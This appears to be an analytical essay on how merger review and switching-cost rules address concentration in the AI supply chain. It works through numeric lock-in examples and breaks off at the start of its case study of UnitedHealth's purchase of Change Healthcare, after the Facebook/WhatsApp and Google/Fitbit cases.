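# Merger review and customer lock-in as checks on concentration in AI infrastructure

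## What merger review tests and how customers become locked in

In a merger review, a competition authority examines whether a takeover is likely to reduce competition substantially. In most big economies, companies must report a large acquisition before they complete it, and the authority can then let the deal through, attach conditions or try to stop it. Lawmakers began the system in an economy of railways, oil and steel, where a buyer acquired plant and market share together. A software company may instead want a target's data or its installed base, meaning the customers and systems that already use its product. Those customers often find it expensive to leave, which economists call lock-in. Some authorities can also address lock-in directly by ordering suppliers to make switching easier.

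Both powers now matter to artificial intelligence, where a few firms supply most of the chips, computing and models behind the leading products. How much these powers can do about that concentration depends partly on which harms the law lets an authority act on, and partly on when lock-in costs buyers money, which happens less often than one might think.

### The legal tests

In the United States, the main rule is section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Courts have read "may" to require a reasonable probability of harm, not certainty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice enforce the rule, but neither can simply forbid a deal. According to the US chapter of Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, the agencies must obtain a preliminary injunction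 from a federal district court even to delay a closing, and the Department of Justice needs a final injunction to block the deal permanently. The FTC can instead seek a permanent block in its own administrative court, though much of the litigation is over the preliminary injunction.

The European Commission reviews the largest deals on behalf of the European Union's member states and itself decides whether to allow them. According to its *Mergers Overview*, the test is whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant firm. Before 2004 the Commission had to show dominance. Since then it has also been able to object to mergers that would significantly impede competition without making the combined firm dominant. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

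The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides whether a merger has led, or may be expected to lead, to a "substantial lessening of competition" in a UK market. Parliament left the phrase undefined. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) describes competition as a process of rivalry in which firms try to win customers over time by offering them a better deal. The CMA uses no fixed market share or number of competitors to decide when a loss of rivalry is substantial. At Phase 1 of a review, a realistic prospect of harm is enough to send a deal on for closer study, and that can mean a likelihood well below 50%. At Phase 2, a group of independent panel members must decide whether harm is more likely than not.

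Deals over data and software usually depend on predictions about how a young market will develop, so it matters how much an authority must prove about the future. The CMA maintains that it need not predict a particular price rise or innovation, and that a lack of historical data does not by itself defeat a case. The UK's appeal tribunal has also held that no theory of harm carries a heavier burden of proof. An American agency has to persuade a judge that its predictions about an equally uncertain future are right, while the merging companies' own experts argue against it.

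Authorities can reach different results on the same deal even though their tests are worded similarly. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), published by the law firm, describes a recent case. Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photography companies, agreed to merge. In February 2026 the Department of Justice cleared the merger without conditions, in part because it regarded image-generating AI as a growing competitor to both companies. In May the CMA cleared it only on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business be sold.

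### Which deals an authority sees

A notification threshold is the size above which companies must report a deal before closing it. In the United States, the main measure is the deal's value, and the FTC raises the thresholds each year in line with the economy. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), in force since 17 February 2026, sets the lowest threshold at $133.9 million. Above $535.5 million, the companies must file whatever their own size, unless an exemption applies. Between the two figures, the filing requirement also depends on the companies' size. Chambers gives the general rule that one side must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets, and the other at least $26.8 million. After filing, the companies usually wait 30 days and may then close the deal if the agencies have neither demanded more information nor sued.

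The EU thresholds are based on turnover, or annual sales. According to the EU chapter of the same Chambers guide, companies must notify the Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. An exception applies if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. A lower, alternative set of thresholds covers deals that touch at least three member states, but it also requires two companies to each have €100 million of EU turnover.

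If a technology giant pays €5 billion for a free messaging or photo app with 40 million users in Europe and €10 million in yearly turnover, the companies don't have to notify the European Commission. The giant meets every part of the European test, but the app's turnover is a tenth of even the lower figure. Turnover is a reasonable measure of a company's importance when customers pay for what they use. It is a poor measure when a young company puts off charging in order to grow, which is when its users may be most valuable to a buyer. In 2017, Germany and Austria added thresholds based on the price of the deal for this reason.

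The American test would catch the same purchase on price alone, but it can miss cheaper ones. According to Chambers, the size-of-person test generally counts only total assets for a target outside manufacturing, unless its sales reach $267.8 million. A company's balance sheet normally leaves out a user base or data set that the company built itself. A software start-up with $15 million of recorded assets could therefore sell for $500 million without a filing.

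A deal that falls below a filing threshold is still subject to merger law. The US agencies can challenge a transaction that nobody had to report, and no statute of limitations applies, though they have used this power infrequently. In Europe, national authorities can refer some deals to the Commission, and several can call in deals below the thresholds for review. In the UK, most companies need not notify, and the CMA examines both the mergers that companies bring to it and others that it selects. The thresholds mainly determine whether an authority has a chance to act before the two businesses combine. Separating them afterwards is far harder, especially when the asset is data. Whether a deal must be filed can also depend on its form. Goodwin points out that many arrangements in which a large firm hires a start-up's leaders and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology fall outside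 the American filing rules.

### How a takeover can damage competition

Authorities build a case around a theory of harm, their specific account of how the deal would damage competition. They compare the future with the merger to the future they expect without it, called the counterfactual.

The oldest theory of harm is the loss of a direct rival. When two firms sell substitutes, customers can play one off against the other, and a merger ends that. The CMA gives the typical example of a merger that involves the market leader and cuts the number of significant competitors from four to three. The theory also covers a potential rival, if the target would have entered the buyer's market or grown into a serious competitor there. Most review work is of this kind. Mergers between firms that do not compete head-to-head have made up less than 20% of the CMA's Phase 1 cases in recent years, and many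 deals for data or an installed base are in that group.

Foreclosure means cutting rivals off from an input or from customers they need, or worsening their access. When a component maker buys a maker of finished products whose competitors depend on the same component, an authority will normally consider whether the merged firm could hurt those competitors by withholding supply, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition as a whole would suffer. Suppose the merged firm earns 10 on each component it sells to a competitor and 40 on each finished product of its own. If it refuses to supply, it loses 10 on every unit the competitor would have sold and gains 40 for each of the competitor's customers who switches to its product. Refusal is profitable if more than a quarter of those customers switch, and most disputes about foreclosure are ultimately about how large that share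 would be. If the competitor can buy the component elsewhere, hardly any customers will switch, and the firm will lose component sales for little gain.

A supplier also learns confidential information about its customers, such as how much they order and when they plan to launch a product. If a competitor of those customers buys the supplier, it gains access to this information even if the supplier continues to serve them. It can then match a new product before the product reaches the market. Customers who foresee this may tell the supplier less and get worse service as a result. The law firm Weil lists access to commercially sensitive information among the harms named in the draft EU merger guidelines that the Commission published in April 2026.

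Entrenchment is the theory that a dominant firm is acquiring an asset that will make its position harder to challenge. The Commission used it in 2023 to block Booking, Europe's leading hotel-booking site, from buying eTraveli, which sells flights. People who book a flight often need a hotel next, so the flight business would have brought Booking customers whom competing hotel sites could not easily reach. Goodwin reports that the draft guidelines made entrenchment a separate theory, which does not require showing that the merged firm would exclude anybody. EUbusiness reported in *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) that the Commission adopted the final text in December 2026 for deals notified after 1 January 2027.

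The entrenchment theory fits purchases of data and customers better than the older theories, because such a purchase often neither removes a competitor nor cuts rivals off from an input. Its weakness is that nearly anything that improves a dominant firm's product also makes the firm harder to dislodge. If travellers find it more convenient to book flights and hotels on one site, that convenience is both the benefit of the merger and the alleged harm. An authority that relies on the theory has to show that rivals could not offer something as good.

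Authorities have rarely stopped the largest technology firms on any of these theories. The Furman report, a 2019 expert review for the UK government cited by the CMA, counted more than 400 acquisitions by the five largest digital firms over the ten years to 2018. No authority had blocked any of them. The count shows how little practice authorities had with such deals, but not how many mistakes they made, since many of the deals were surely harmless.

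### Remedies

Most problematic mergers in the EU go ahead with conditions, according to the European Commission, which gives the examples of selling part of the combined business and licensing technology to another company. These conditions are called remedies. A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually through the sale of a business. A behavioural remedy is a promise about conduct, such as continuing to supply competitors on the existing terms.

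A sale requires less oversight than a promise to keep supplying rivals. Once a company has sold a factory to a capable competitor, the authority has little left to do. A promise doesn't remove the incentive to refuse supply. In the example above, refusal is still profitable if at least a quarter of the customers switch to the company, as is anything with the same effect, such as slow delivery or late technical information. Someone has to monitor this for as long as the promise lasts, and the company knows more about its own conduct than the monitor does. But a sale can destroy the benefits of a merger, and in some deals there is no separate business to sell.

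American enforcers largely stopped negotiating remedies under the previous administration but have since resumed. Goodwin cites the settlement over Boeing's purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, a maker of aircraft parts. It included the sale of some businesses and commitments to keep supplying Boeing's rivals.

### Why data is unlike a factory

Data is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of a data set leaves no less of it for others. In a merger review, a buyer can therefore argue that the purchase takes nothing from competitors, who remain free to collect similar data or license it. But the same property makes an order to sell data much less effective than an order to sell a factory. The seller may keep a copy, or may already have used the data to improve a product that it keeps, and deleting the copy does not undo the improvement.

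The other difference is that the value of data depends on what its owner can combine it with. For example, one company might have records of where millions of phones have been, identified only by device number, while a retailer knows its customers' names, purchases and device numbers. The location records alone might sell for little, but the retailer could use them to see which of its customers visit which competing shops. The location company's turnover and market share would not reveal this, and the two firms do not compete. The price might reveal it, because a buyer who can combine the data will pay far more than the target's sales would justify. The CMA notes that it now examines evidence on deal valuation more closely.

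Remedies for data therefore tend to be behavioural. An authority can require a data silo, which keeps the target's data technically separate from the buyer's data, but this also prevents any benefit from combining them. It can accept a firewall, a set of internal rules against one unit of a company seeing data held by another, but a firewall depends on employees following rules that may go against their employer's interest. It can also require the merged firm to give competitors access to the data, though this may spread a privacy problem if the data concern people.

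### How lock-in costs a buyer money

A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. For a business customer, it may include converting records, rewriting software that connects to the old product and retraining staff, as well as the risk that something fails on the day of the move. Lock-in occurs when these costs let a supplier charge more, or offer less, without losing the customer. The economist Paul Klemperer worked out the theory in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) and later papers, and Joseph Farrell and Klemperer surveyed the field in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007).

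A buyer needs a service for two years and values it at 100 a year. Two suppliers can each provide it at a cost of 60 a year. If switching is free, competition holds the price at 60 in both years and the buyer pays 120 in total.

If switching instead costs 30, a buyer who moves in year two spends at least 90, because the rival cannot charge less than 60. The incumbent can therefore charge 90, make a profit of 30, and keep the customer. Both suppliers could foresee this profit when they bid for the first contract, so each was willing to lose up to 30 in year one, and competition pushed the first price down to 30. The buyer pays 30 and then 90, which again makes 120. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". More generally, with a yearly cost c and a switching cost s, as long as c + s stays below what the service is worth to the buyer, the prices are c − s and then c +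 s, which add up to 2c whatever the switching cost.

This result requires competition for the first contract and a buyer who anticipates the second price. If only one supplier exists when the buyer first signs, and no other has appeared by year two, the supplier charges the full 100 each time and the buyer pays 200 in total. If a rival unexpectedly appears in year two, the incumbent only has to lower its price to 90, whereas a buyer free to switch would have paid 60.

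The buyer and supplier may also fail to foresee a price increase. Suppose a supplier has a reputation for charging its customers 60 every year. A buyer signs at 60 with no opening discount, because neither side expects a high price later. Then another company, which cares less about the reputation, buys the supplier and charges 90. The buyer pays 150 in total, and no opening discount offset the extra 30. If several companies bid for the supplier, much of that 30 goes to the old owners in the purchase price, and the new owner then needs the higher charges to recover what it paid.

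| Situation | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers, free switching | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Two suppliers, switching costs 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| No rival in either year | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Buyer expects 60 a year, new owner in year two | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The purchase in the last row is hard for merger review to address because it leaves the number of suppliers at two and doesn't change their costs or products. The CMA defines a theory of harm as a hypothesis about how a merger could harm the process of rivalry, and here the rivalry was already too weak to protect a customer who had signed. An authority would need a further argument, such as that the new owner will bundle the product with others and so make it harder for competitors to win the customer at all. Such arguments are hard to sustain. When Palo Alto Networks, a network-security company, paid roughly $25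 billion for CyberArk, whose software guards privileged logins, Goodwin saw potential for theories of harm about bundling and platform lock-in, but the deal drew no challenge in the United States.

If a regulator makes switching easier and cuts its cost from 30 to 10, the new owner can charge only 70, and the buyer in the last row pays 130 instead of 150. A buyer who signs a competitive first contract under the rule still pays 120 in total, 50 in the first year and 70 in the second. The rule doesn't help a buyer who faces a monopoly in both years. A supplier that sold at 30 in year one, counting on 90 in year two, would collect only 70 if the rule arrived in between, and would lose 20 over the two years. Suppliers who object to switching rules often have something like this in mind, and their objection is fair if they really did give the discount.

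Actual markets differ from the example in ways that mostly hurt buyers. A supplier often has to charge old and new customers the same price, and one with many old customers would rather keep that price high than cut it to win new ones. Farrell and Klemperer also stress that a newcomer can survive by selling to customers who have not yet chosen a supplier, but one that needs large scale must win many customers from incumbents at once, and must in effect pay each of them to switch. They conclude that competition for the first contract can sometimes substitute for ordinary competition, but more often does not.

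### The frontier AI supply chain

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, depend on a chain of suppliers that starts with the makers of chip-making tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Among chip factories, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that other firms design, ahead of Samsung and Intel. Nvidia leads in designing AI chips, ahead of AMD and of Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres. Cloud computing companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy the chips in bulk and rent out the computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the leading models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with them, often by publishing models that anyone can run. People use the models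 through products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app, Microsoft's Copilot and coding tools like Cursor.

Most firms in the chain buy from the layer below and sell to the layer above. Only a takeover within a layer removes a direct rival, so the concerns about a takeover across layers tend to be that the merged firm could cut rivals off from supplies or customers, or learn their secrets. Some firms operate in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and sells products built on them, so it competes with Anthropic in models while also selling it computing power.

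Lock-in varies along the chain. A developer that reaches a model through a standard interface can sometimes switch to another by changing a few lines of code. A company that has stored years of records with one cloud provider and built its software around that provider's services would pay much more to switch. In the product layer, switching is harder the more a tool is part of daily routines, and a supplier's installed base (also called its deployment footprint) can be worth more to an acquirer than its technology.

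## Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and Google's purchase of Fitbit

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging app WhatsApp for $19 billion. The price was roughly 1,900 times WhatsApp's 2013 revenue of about $10 million. The app carried no advertising, but it had 600 million users. In November 2019 Google agreed to pay $2.1 billion for Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers and smartwatches. That was only about 1.4 times Fitbit's yearly revenue, but the purchase would give Google data on how Fitbit's customers slept and exercised.

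The European Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in five weeks without conditions. It took six months to review Google's purchase of Fitbit and allowed it only after Google made promises that last ten years or more. Google had a much stronger position in search advertising than Facebook had held in online advertising in 2014. Between the two reviews, the Commission had also developed a way to compare data sets.

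### How the WhatsApp deal reached the Commission

Facebook did not have to notify the European Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp because WhatsApp's EU sales were below the turnover thresholds, according to Competition Law Review's *The European Commission unconditionally clears the Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2015). Some member states could still review the deal because their tests count market share as well as turnover. Facebook asked the Commission to take over under Article 4(5) of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows this request when a deal faces review in at least three member states. The Commission takes over unless one of those states objects.

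The European Commission examined Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, one of the largest technology deals of the decade, because Facebook preferred one review to several. A buyer that expected a tougher review from the Commission could have left the review to the national authorities.

### Why the Commission found no harm

Telecoms companies opposed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which was replacing their text messages, according to AFP's *EU clears Facebook's $19 bn buyout of WhatsApp* (2014). The European Commission cleared the purchase and explained its reasons for three markets in a press release, *Mergers* (2014).

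Facebook already had its own messaging app, Messenger, with 300 million users. The Commission decided that Messenger and WhatsApp were not close competitors, because people joined WhatsApp with a phone number and Messenger with a Facebook profile, and many used both on the same phone. Messaging apps have network effects, meaning that an app becomes more useful as more people join it, which can keep newcomers out. The Commission thought this danger was small because a new app cost little to launch, users could easily run several at once, and the leaders in this young market often changed. It found that the two companies were distant competitors at most in social networking. Many WhatsApp users were already on Facebook, so even combining the two services would have brought Facebook few new members.

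The data mattered mainly in the third market, online advertising. Facebook might show ads on WhatsApp or use WhatsApp users' data to target the ads it already sold. The Commission concluded that neither would harm competition, because advertisers would still have enough other suppliers of targeted ads and a large amount of useful data would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control. The Commission treated any loss of privacy as a matter for other laws.

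This is a good answer to the worry that Facebook would corner the supply of data, since other firms could still collect their own. It is weaker against the worry that Facebook would know more about each person than anyone else could, because a rival that knows what people buy still doesn't know whom they message every day.

### What Facebook said about matching accounts

To combine two sets of data about the same people, the owner has to know which records belong to the same person. Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match Facebook accounts to WhatsApp accounts automatically. It said so in the notification form and again on 23 September, in reply to a request for information. *Big data big representations big implications*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, quotes another submission that described joining the two services as a source of "significant technical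 difficulties". *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that matching also mattered for network effects, because easy matching would have helped Facebook turn two networks into one.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The European Commission opened a case, and in May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information, the first such fine under the merger rules in force since 2004. According to *Mergers* (2017), the Commission's press release on the fine, automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and Facebook's staff knew it. Facebook acknowledged in the proceedings that it had been negligent, and in a public statement it called the errors unintentional.

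The law allowed a fine of up to 1% of turnover, which for Facebook would have been about €250 million. The actual fine was about 0.6% of WhatsApp's purchase price. For a buyer that needed to mislead an authority to complete a deal of this size, such a penalty would be a small extra cost.

The Commission left the clearance in place. It said its 2014 assessment had also considered the possibility that Facebook could match the accounts, and had still found no harm in any of the three markets. The European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the fine in *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017) but regretted that the Commission had done nothing about the combined data. If the Commission's account is right, Facebook's false statement did not affect the outcome, because the ability to connect hundreds of millions of phone numbers to Facebook profiles made no difference to the analysis. This suggests that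 an objection based on data had little chance in 2014.

Germany's competition authority addressed the combined data under a different law, the ban on abuse of a dominant position. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, in *German FCO forces Facebook to change its data collection policy*, the authority decided in February 2019 that Facebook had abused its dominance by letting people use the social network only if they agreed that it could collect data about them elsewhere, including from WhatsApp and Instagram, and link it to their accounts. Facebook, now Meta, contested the decision until October 2024, ten years after it completed the WhatsApp purchase.

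### The American attempt to undo the purchase

The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 at the time and let both close. In December 2020 it sued, arguing that Facebook (now Meta) had used the two purchases to maintain a monopoly in "personal social networking". The suit could have forced Meta to sell both apps. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 (Ortutay, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*, Associated Press, 2025).

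The outcome depended on whether Meta held a monopoly in 2025, because the FTC sued under a law that lets it seek an injunction only against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. Proof of past monopoly power did not settle that question, according to *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Skadden. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, writes in its summary of the ruling that the court found ample evidence that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

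The ruling does not settle whether the purchases did harm in 2012 or 2014. It gives some support to the Commission's prediction that positions in these markets change quickly, since TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought WhatsApp. But that change came in short videos. In messaging, where the Commission had expected new apps to keep the merged company in check, WhatsApp has grown from 600 million users to more than 3 billion. An authority that waits to see whether a purchase does harm may also find that the market it meant to protect has become a different one.

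### Apple, Shazam and the four features of a data set

The Commission looked more closely at data in 2018, when Apple bought Shazam, an app that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. This deal was also below the EU turnover thresholds, but Austria asked the Commission to review it and six other countries joined the request. Shazam could see which other music apps its users had on their phones, so Apple might have learned who used Spotify, the main rival to its own music service, and aimed offers at those people. The Commission concluded that this would add little to what Apple could already do, and it cleared the deal without conditions that September.

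The Commission judged how much Shazam's data was worth to a competitor by comparing it with other data sets on four features. These were variety (the number of different kinds of information), velocity (the speed at which the owner collects new data), volume (the amount of data), and value (the data's economic relevance to the use in question).

The Commission used the same features to assess Fitbit. It measured volume partly in user-days. If a company collects data from 10 people on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, it has 23 user-days. This is a better measure than the number of registered accounts, because many people stop wearing a fitness tracker after a while and then produce no data.

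Anyone with access to the records can measure the first three features, but the value of the data depends on who wants it and what for. Other makers of watches and trackers collected about as much data as Fitbit, about as often and of similar variety, so Fitbit was one source among several for companies developing health services. But none of those makers seemed to offer its data for advertising, and none of Google's competitors in advertising had anything equivalent. Most of the Commission's decision on Fitbit follows from the fact that its data was easy to replace for health services but hard to replace for advertising.

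### How Fitbit's data could have harmed advertisers

Google and Fitbit barely competed, so the usual objection to a merger did not apply. The European Commission's *Case M.9660* (2020), the full decision on the deal, relies instead on a passage in the Commission's older guidelines. That passage covers mergers that make it harder for rivals to enter or grow by giving a company control over an asset. That reasoning is close to the entrenchment theory in the 2026 guidelines.

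Google already held more than 90% of search advertising in every national market for which the Commission could calculate a share. The argument is that Fitbit's data would add to what Google knew about people and let it target ads more precisely. One company that answered the Commission's questions gave the example of a maker of €500 triathlon suits, which could show its ads only to people whose exercise records identified them as triathletes. Google might also draw conclusions from Fitbit's users about similar people who had never owned a Fitbit. Competitors could not obtain comparable data quickly or cheaply, so they would lose advertisers, and Google could then raise its prices or innovate less.

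Google answered that this was an "efficiency offence", because the alleged harm was a better product for advertisers. It estimated that Fitbit's data could improve the targeting of ads that brought in at most 0.5% of its search advertising revenue, and pointed out that it had publicly promised not to use the data for ads. The Commission replied that a public pledge is not legally binding, and noted complaints that Google had not kept to statements it made when it bought the AI company DeepMind. It accepted that ads might improve at first, but expected the later harm from weaker competition to outweigh that benefit.

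The Commission's evidence was weaker than its conclusion required. Much of it came from questionnaires to advertising companies, some of which competed with Google and had reason to oppose the deal, and the Commission did not estimate how much prices would rise. It considered Fitbit's data probably valuable for display ads, the banners on web pages, but said only that it "cannot be excluded" that the data is valuable for search ads. Yet its firmest finding of harm was about search ads, because Google was dominant there. The argument therefore depended more on Google's existing strength than on the importance of Fitbit's data. Google offered remedies, so no court tested the argument.

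The Commission was also concerned that Google might cut off health apps that used Fitbit's data, and that it might make rival watches work less well with phones running its Android operating system. Google made a separate promise to address each concern.

### The data silo

Google's main promise was not to use health and fitness data from Fitbit devices for advertising. It backed this with a separate data store that its ad systems cannot read. The promise covers heart rate and other measurements, location records from exercise, information users enter themselves, and anything Google derives from these. It applies to users in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

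Google's engineers and product staff can still work with the data for other purposes, but they need documented approval, and Google must log each time they open the silo. Other Google services can read the data under rules that exclude any use for ads. A silo is easier to check than a firewall, such as the one an American court assessed in UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare, because an auditor can compare the logs with the list of people who had permission. With a firewall, the auditor often has to find out what employees said to one another.

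The silo also covers Google's future watches and trackers, whatever their brand. Otherwise Google could have dropped the Fitbit name and collected the same information through a new product. The decision also forbids Google to send the data to an outside company and get it back for use in advertising.

Some companies warned the Commission that the silo would not prevent "algorithm contamination". For example, if YouTube used a person's exercise records to choose which videos to recommend, and Google's advertising system then learned from which videos the person watched, the advertising system would gain some of the information in those records without receiving them. The Commission accepted that this could happen but judged the effect extremely small, relying on Google's own estimates, and decided that a rule against it would be disproportionate. That may well be right for a smartwatch maker's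 data. But a silo only separates records, and what a company's software has learned from them can still move between its systems. In a purchase where the main use of the data is to train AI models, that gap could matter more than the separation of the records.

Google also had to let each user in the area choose whether its other services, such as Search, Maps and YouTube, could use their health data. This reduces the contamination problem, since users who refuse contribute no health data to those services. The requirement is closer to a privacy rule than to a usual merger remedy, although according to the text it falls outside the privacy regulators' powers.

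### The promises to health apps and rival watchmakers

Many health and fitness apps request Fitbit data through a software interface, with the user's consent. The running app Strava was among the interface's largest users. Google promised to keep this access open and free of charge. The promise first ran for five years and covered only European users' data. After other companies objected, Google extended it to ten years and to users worldwide, though only for apps available in Europe.

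The final text includes an update rule because a promise to share only what Fitbit shared in 2020 would have lost its value as new sensors appeared. If at least three of the five largest makers of watches and trackers other than Google give developers free access to a new type of measurement, Google must do the same with its own. In October 2020 those five were Apple, Xiaomi, Huawei, Samsung and Garmin. The Commission rejected a stronger proposal to let outside developers see everything Google sees, because Fitbit had never offered that much.

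The third promise protects companies that make watches for Android phones. Google promised to keep the basic functions they need, such as connecting by Bluetooth, showing messages and using the phone's camera, available for free and on the same terms as for its own watches. It must also give watchmakers any other Android function that it makes generally available to app developers. It can still build features that only its own watches have.

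All three promises run for ten years, and the Commission can extend the advertising promise by up to ten more. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2020), the press release on the clearance, attributes this option to Google's entrenched position in online advertising. An independent trustee, whom Google pays and the Commission approves, monitors compliance. The trustee must have a technical expert and can inspect Google's records and systems. It audits the silo twice a year and reports to the Commission. App developers and watchmakers who think Google has broken a promise to them can use a fast-track dispute procedure.

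### The criticism that the Commission looked too narrowly

In 2019 a group of experts advised the Commission to treat a large platform's related products as one "ecosystem" when the platform buys a smaller company. Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit*, an article on the legal publisher's blog, criticises the Commission for missing an ideal chance to follow this advice. The Commission assessed possible harm from the deal separately in search, advertising, phones, watches and health services. It did not ask whether Fitbit would help Google gain the same position in watches that it shares with Apple in phones. It also included the Apple Watch in the watch market, although that watch does not work with Android phones, so Android users had fewer choices than the market shares implied.

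The article's strongest point is that the Commission's reasoning on health care was inconsistent with its reasoning on advertising. In advertising, the Commission worried that Google could combine Fitbit's records with its other data and learn things that no rival could. It found no such danger in health care, partly because Google and Fitbit did not compete in collecting or selling health data. But the Commission had found a problem in advertising even though the two companies did not compete there either.

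The Commission's reasons for the difference were that Google was dominant in search advertising, whereas in health services it faced Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and many others. The Commission also concluded from internal documents that the data was not central to Google's reasons for buying Fitbit. It cited Amazon's new health tracker, Halo, as an example of a powerful company entering the field. These are fair grounds for expecting less harm, but the market had hardly formed, and Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023.

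Throughout the decision, the Commission also relied on the principle that merger review deals with what a merger changes. Google could have built its own watch and gathered much of the same data without buying another company. The Commission used this reasoning to reject demands for a wider silo that would have covered location data from apps such as Google Search. The ecosystem approach would still be limited to what a merger changes. At most, it might make it easier to see how several small gains add up.

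The article also objects to the promise about rival watches, because Google is allowed to favour its own products as long as it treats competing watchmakers no worse than other app developers. The objection is right about functions that Google adds later, but too harsh on the basic ones, where the text forbids Google to treat its own watches better.

### An economic model of a data-driven merger

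*Data-Driven Mergers and Personalization* (2022), by Zhijun Chen, Chongwoo Choe, Jiajia Cong and Noriaki Matsushima, models this kind of purchase. Firms in one market, such as watches, collect data about their customers when they sell to them. Firms in a second market, such as health services, can use that data. A firm from the first market merges with one from the second. The economists assume that customers get extra benefit from using both of the merged firm's products together, and that the firm can use the data to adapt its service and price to each customer.

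They find that the merger lowers prices in the first market and generally raises them in the second. The combination creates value, but the merged firm takes most of it through personalised prices. If the benefit of using both products is large enough, the firm can take over both markets, and customers lose more if the remaining competitors then close.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Several companies offer health coaching for 60, which just covers their costs, and a customer who values the service at 100 is better off by 40. After the merger, the combined firm can use data from her watch in its coaching, which makes its service worth 130 to her. It charges her 90. She is still better off by 40, so she accepts, and the firm earns 30 more than its costs. Each watch it sells now brings in an extra 30 from coaching, so it cuts the price of its watches to attract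 more buyers, and she gains from the cheaper watch. Other watchmakers have no coaching income and may eventually leave the market, as may the other coaching companies once most customers have a watch that favours the combined firm. If no other coaching company is left, the firm can charge her 130, and she no longer gains anything from the service.

An authority that looked at this market soon after the merger would see cheaper watches and better coaching, because the harm depends on competitors leaving, which might take years. Under the model, the silo also appears to protect a different market from the one where this harm would arise, since it keeps the data out of advertising but lets Google use it in a health service if the user agrees.

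The model is theoretical and was not estimated with data from any real merger. It also assumes that a firm can charge each customer a different price, which customers may resent or the law may restrict. The mechanism would work differently in advertising, where advertisers pay Google and the person wearing the watch pays nothing. The model therefore gives a reason to examine health services more closely, but it does not show that the Commission was wrong about them.

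### Australia, the United States and the years since

Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, rejected promises from Google similar to those the Commission had accepted a few days earlier. It doubted that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce long-term promises about conduct in such a complex industry from Australia. Andrea Coscelli, then the head of the CMA, also criticised the remedies. The US Department of Justice was still investigating when the waiting period ran out, and it did not sue. Google completed the purchase in January 2021, while the American and Australian investigations were still open. Australia did not require companies to notify the ACCC of mergers until January 2026.

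Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the European promises have worked, because the trustee reports to the Commission and the text does not require anyone to publish the reports. The Commission has published no decision finding a breach, which could mean that Google has complied well, that nobody noticed its breaches, or that it quietly corrected them.

Some of the drafting looks wise given Google's later product changes. Google launched the Pixel Watch in 2022 and stopped making new Fitbit smartwatches in 2024. Since 2023 it has also been moving Fitbit users to Google accounts, with a final deadline it postponed from 2025 to 2026. The commitments cover the Pixel Watch and keep a user's data in the silo after a change of account, whereas a promise limited to Fitbit watches and Fitbit accounts would have covered fewer people every year.

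The promises end in December 2030, though the Commission can decide during the final year to extend the one on advertising. They do not require Google to delete the data in the silo when they end. If the advertising promise lapses, data protection law and Google's own policies will be the main limits on using that data for ads.

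## UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare

The US Department of Justice went to trial in August 2022 to stop UnitedHealth Group from buying Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. UnitedHealth owns the largest health insurer in the United States. Change carried insurance claims between doctors and insurers, including UnitedHealth's competitors. The government argued that UnitedHealth would study its rivals' claims and copy what they did well. This theory was similar to the European Commission's theory about Fitbit's data, which no court tested. After a trial of just over two weeks, Judge Carl Nichols rejected the government's argument and two others.

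### What Change did

After treating an insured patient, an American doctor sends the insurer a claim, which is in effect a bill. The insurer checks the claim and decides how much to pay. Nearly all claims travel through clearinghouses, companies that connect doctors and hospitals to insurers electronically. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse, and just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through it.

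The claim shows the diagnosis, the treatment and the price the doctor asks. The insurer's reply shows what it agreed to pay, the discount it had negotiated and which items it refused. Anyone who read enough of these replies could work out an insurer's rules. Suppose an insurer refuses nearly every claim for a knee scan unless the patient has first had six weeks of physiotherapy, and it spends less on knee patients than other insurers do. A competitor that sees this in the data can adopt the rule without the years of trial and error behind it.

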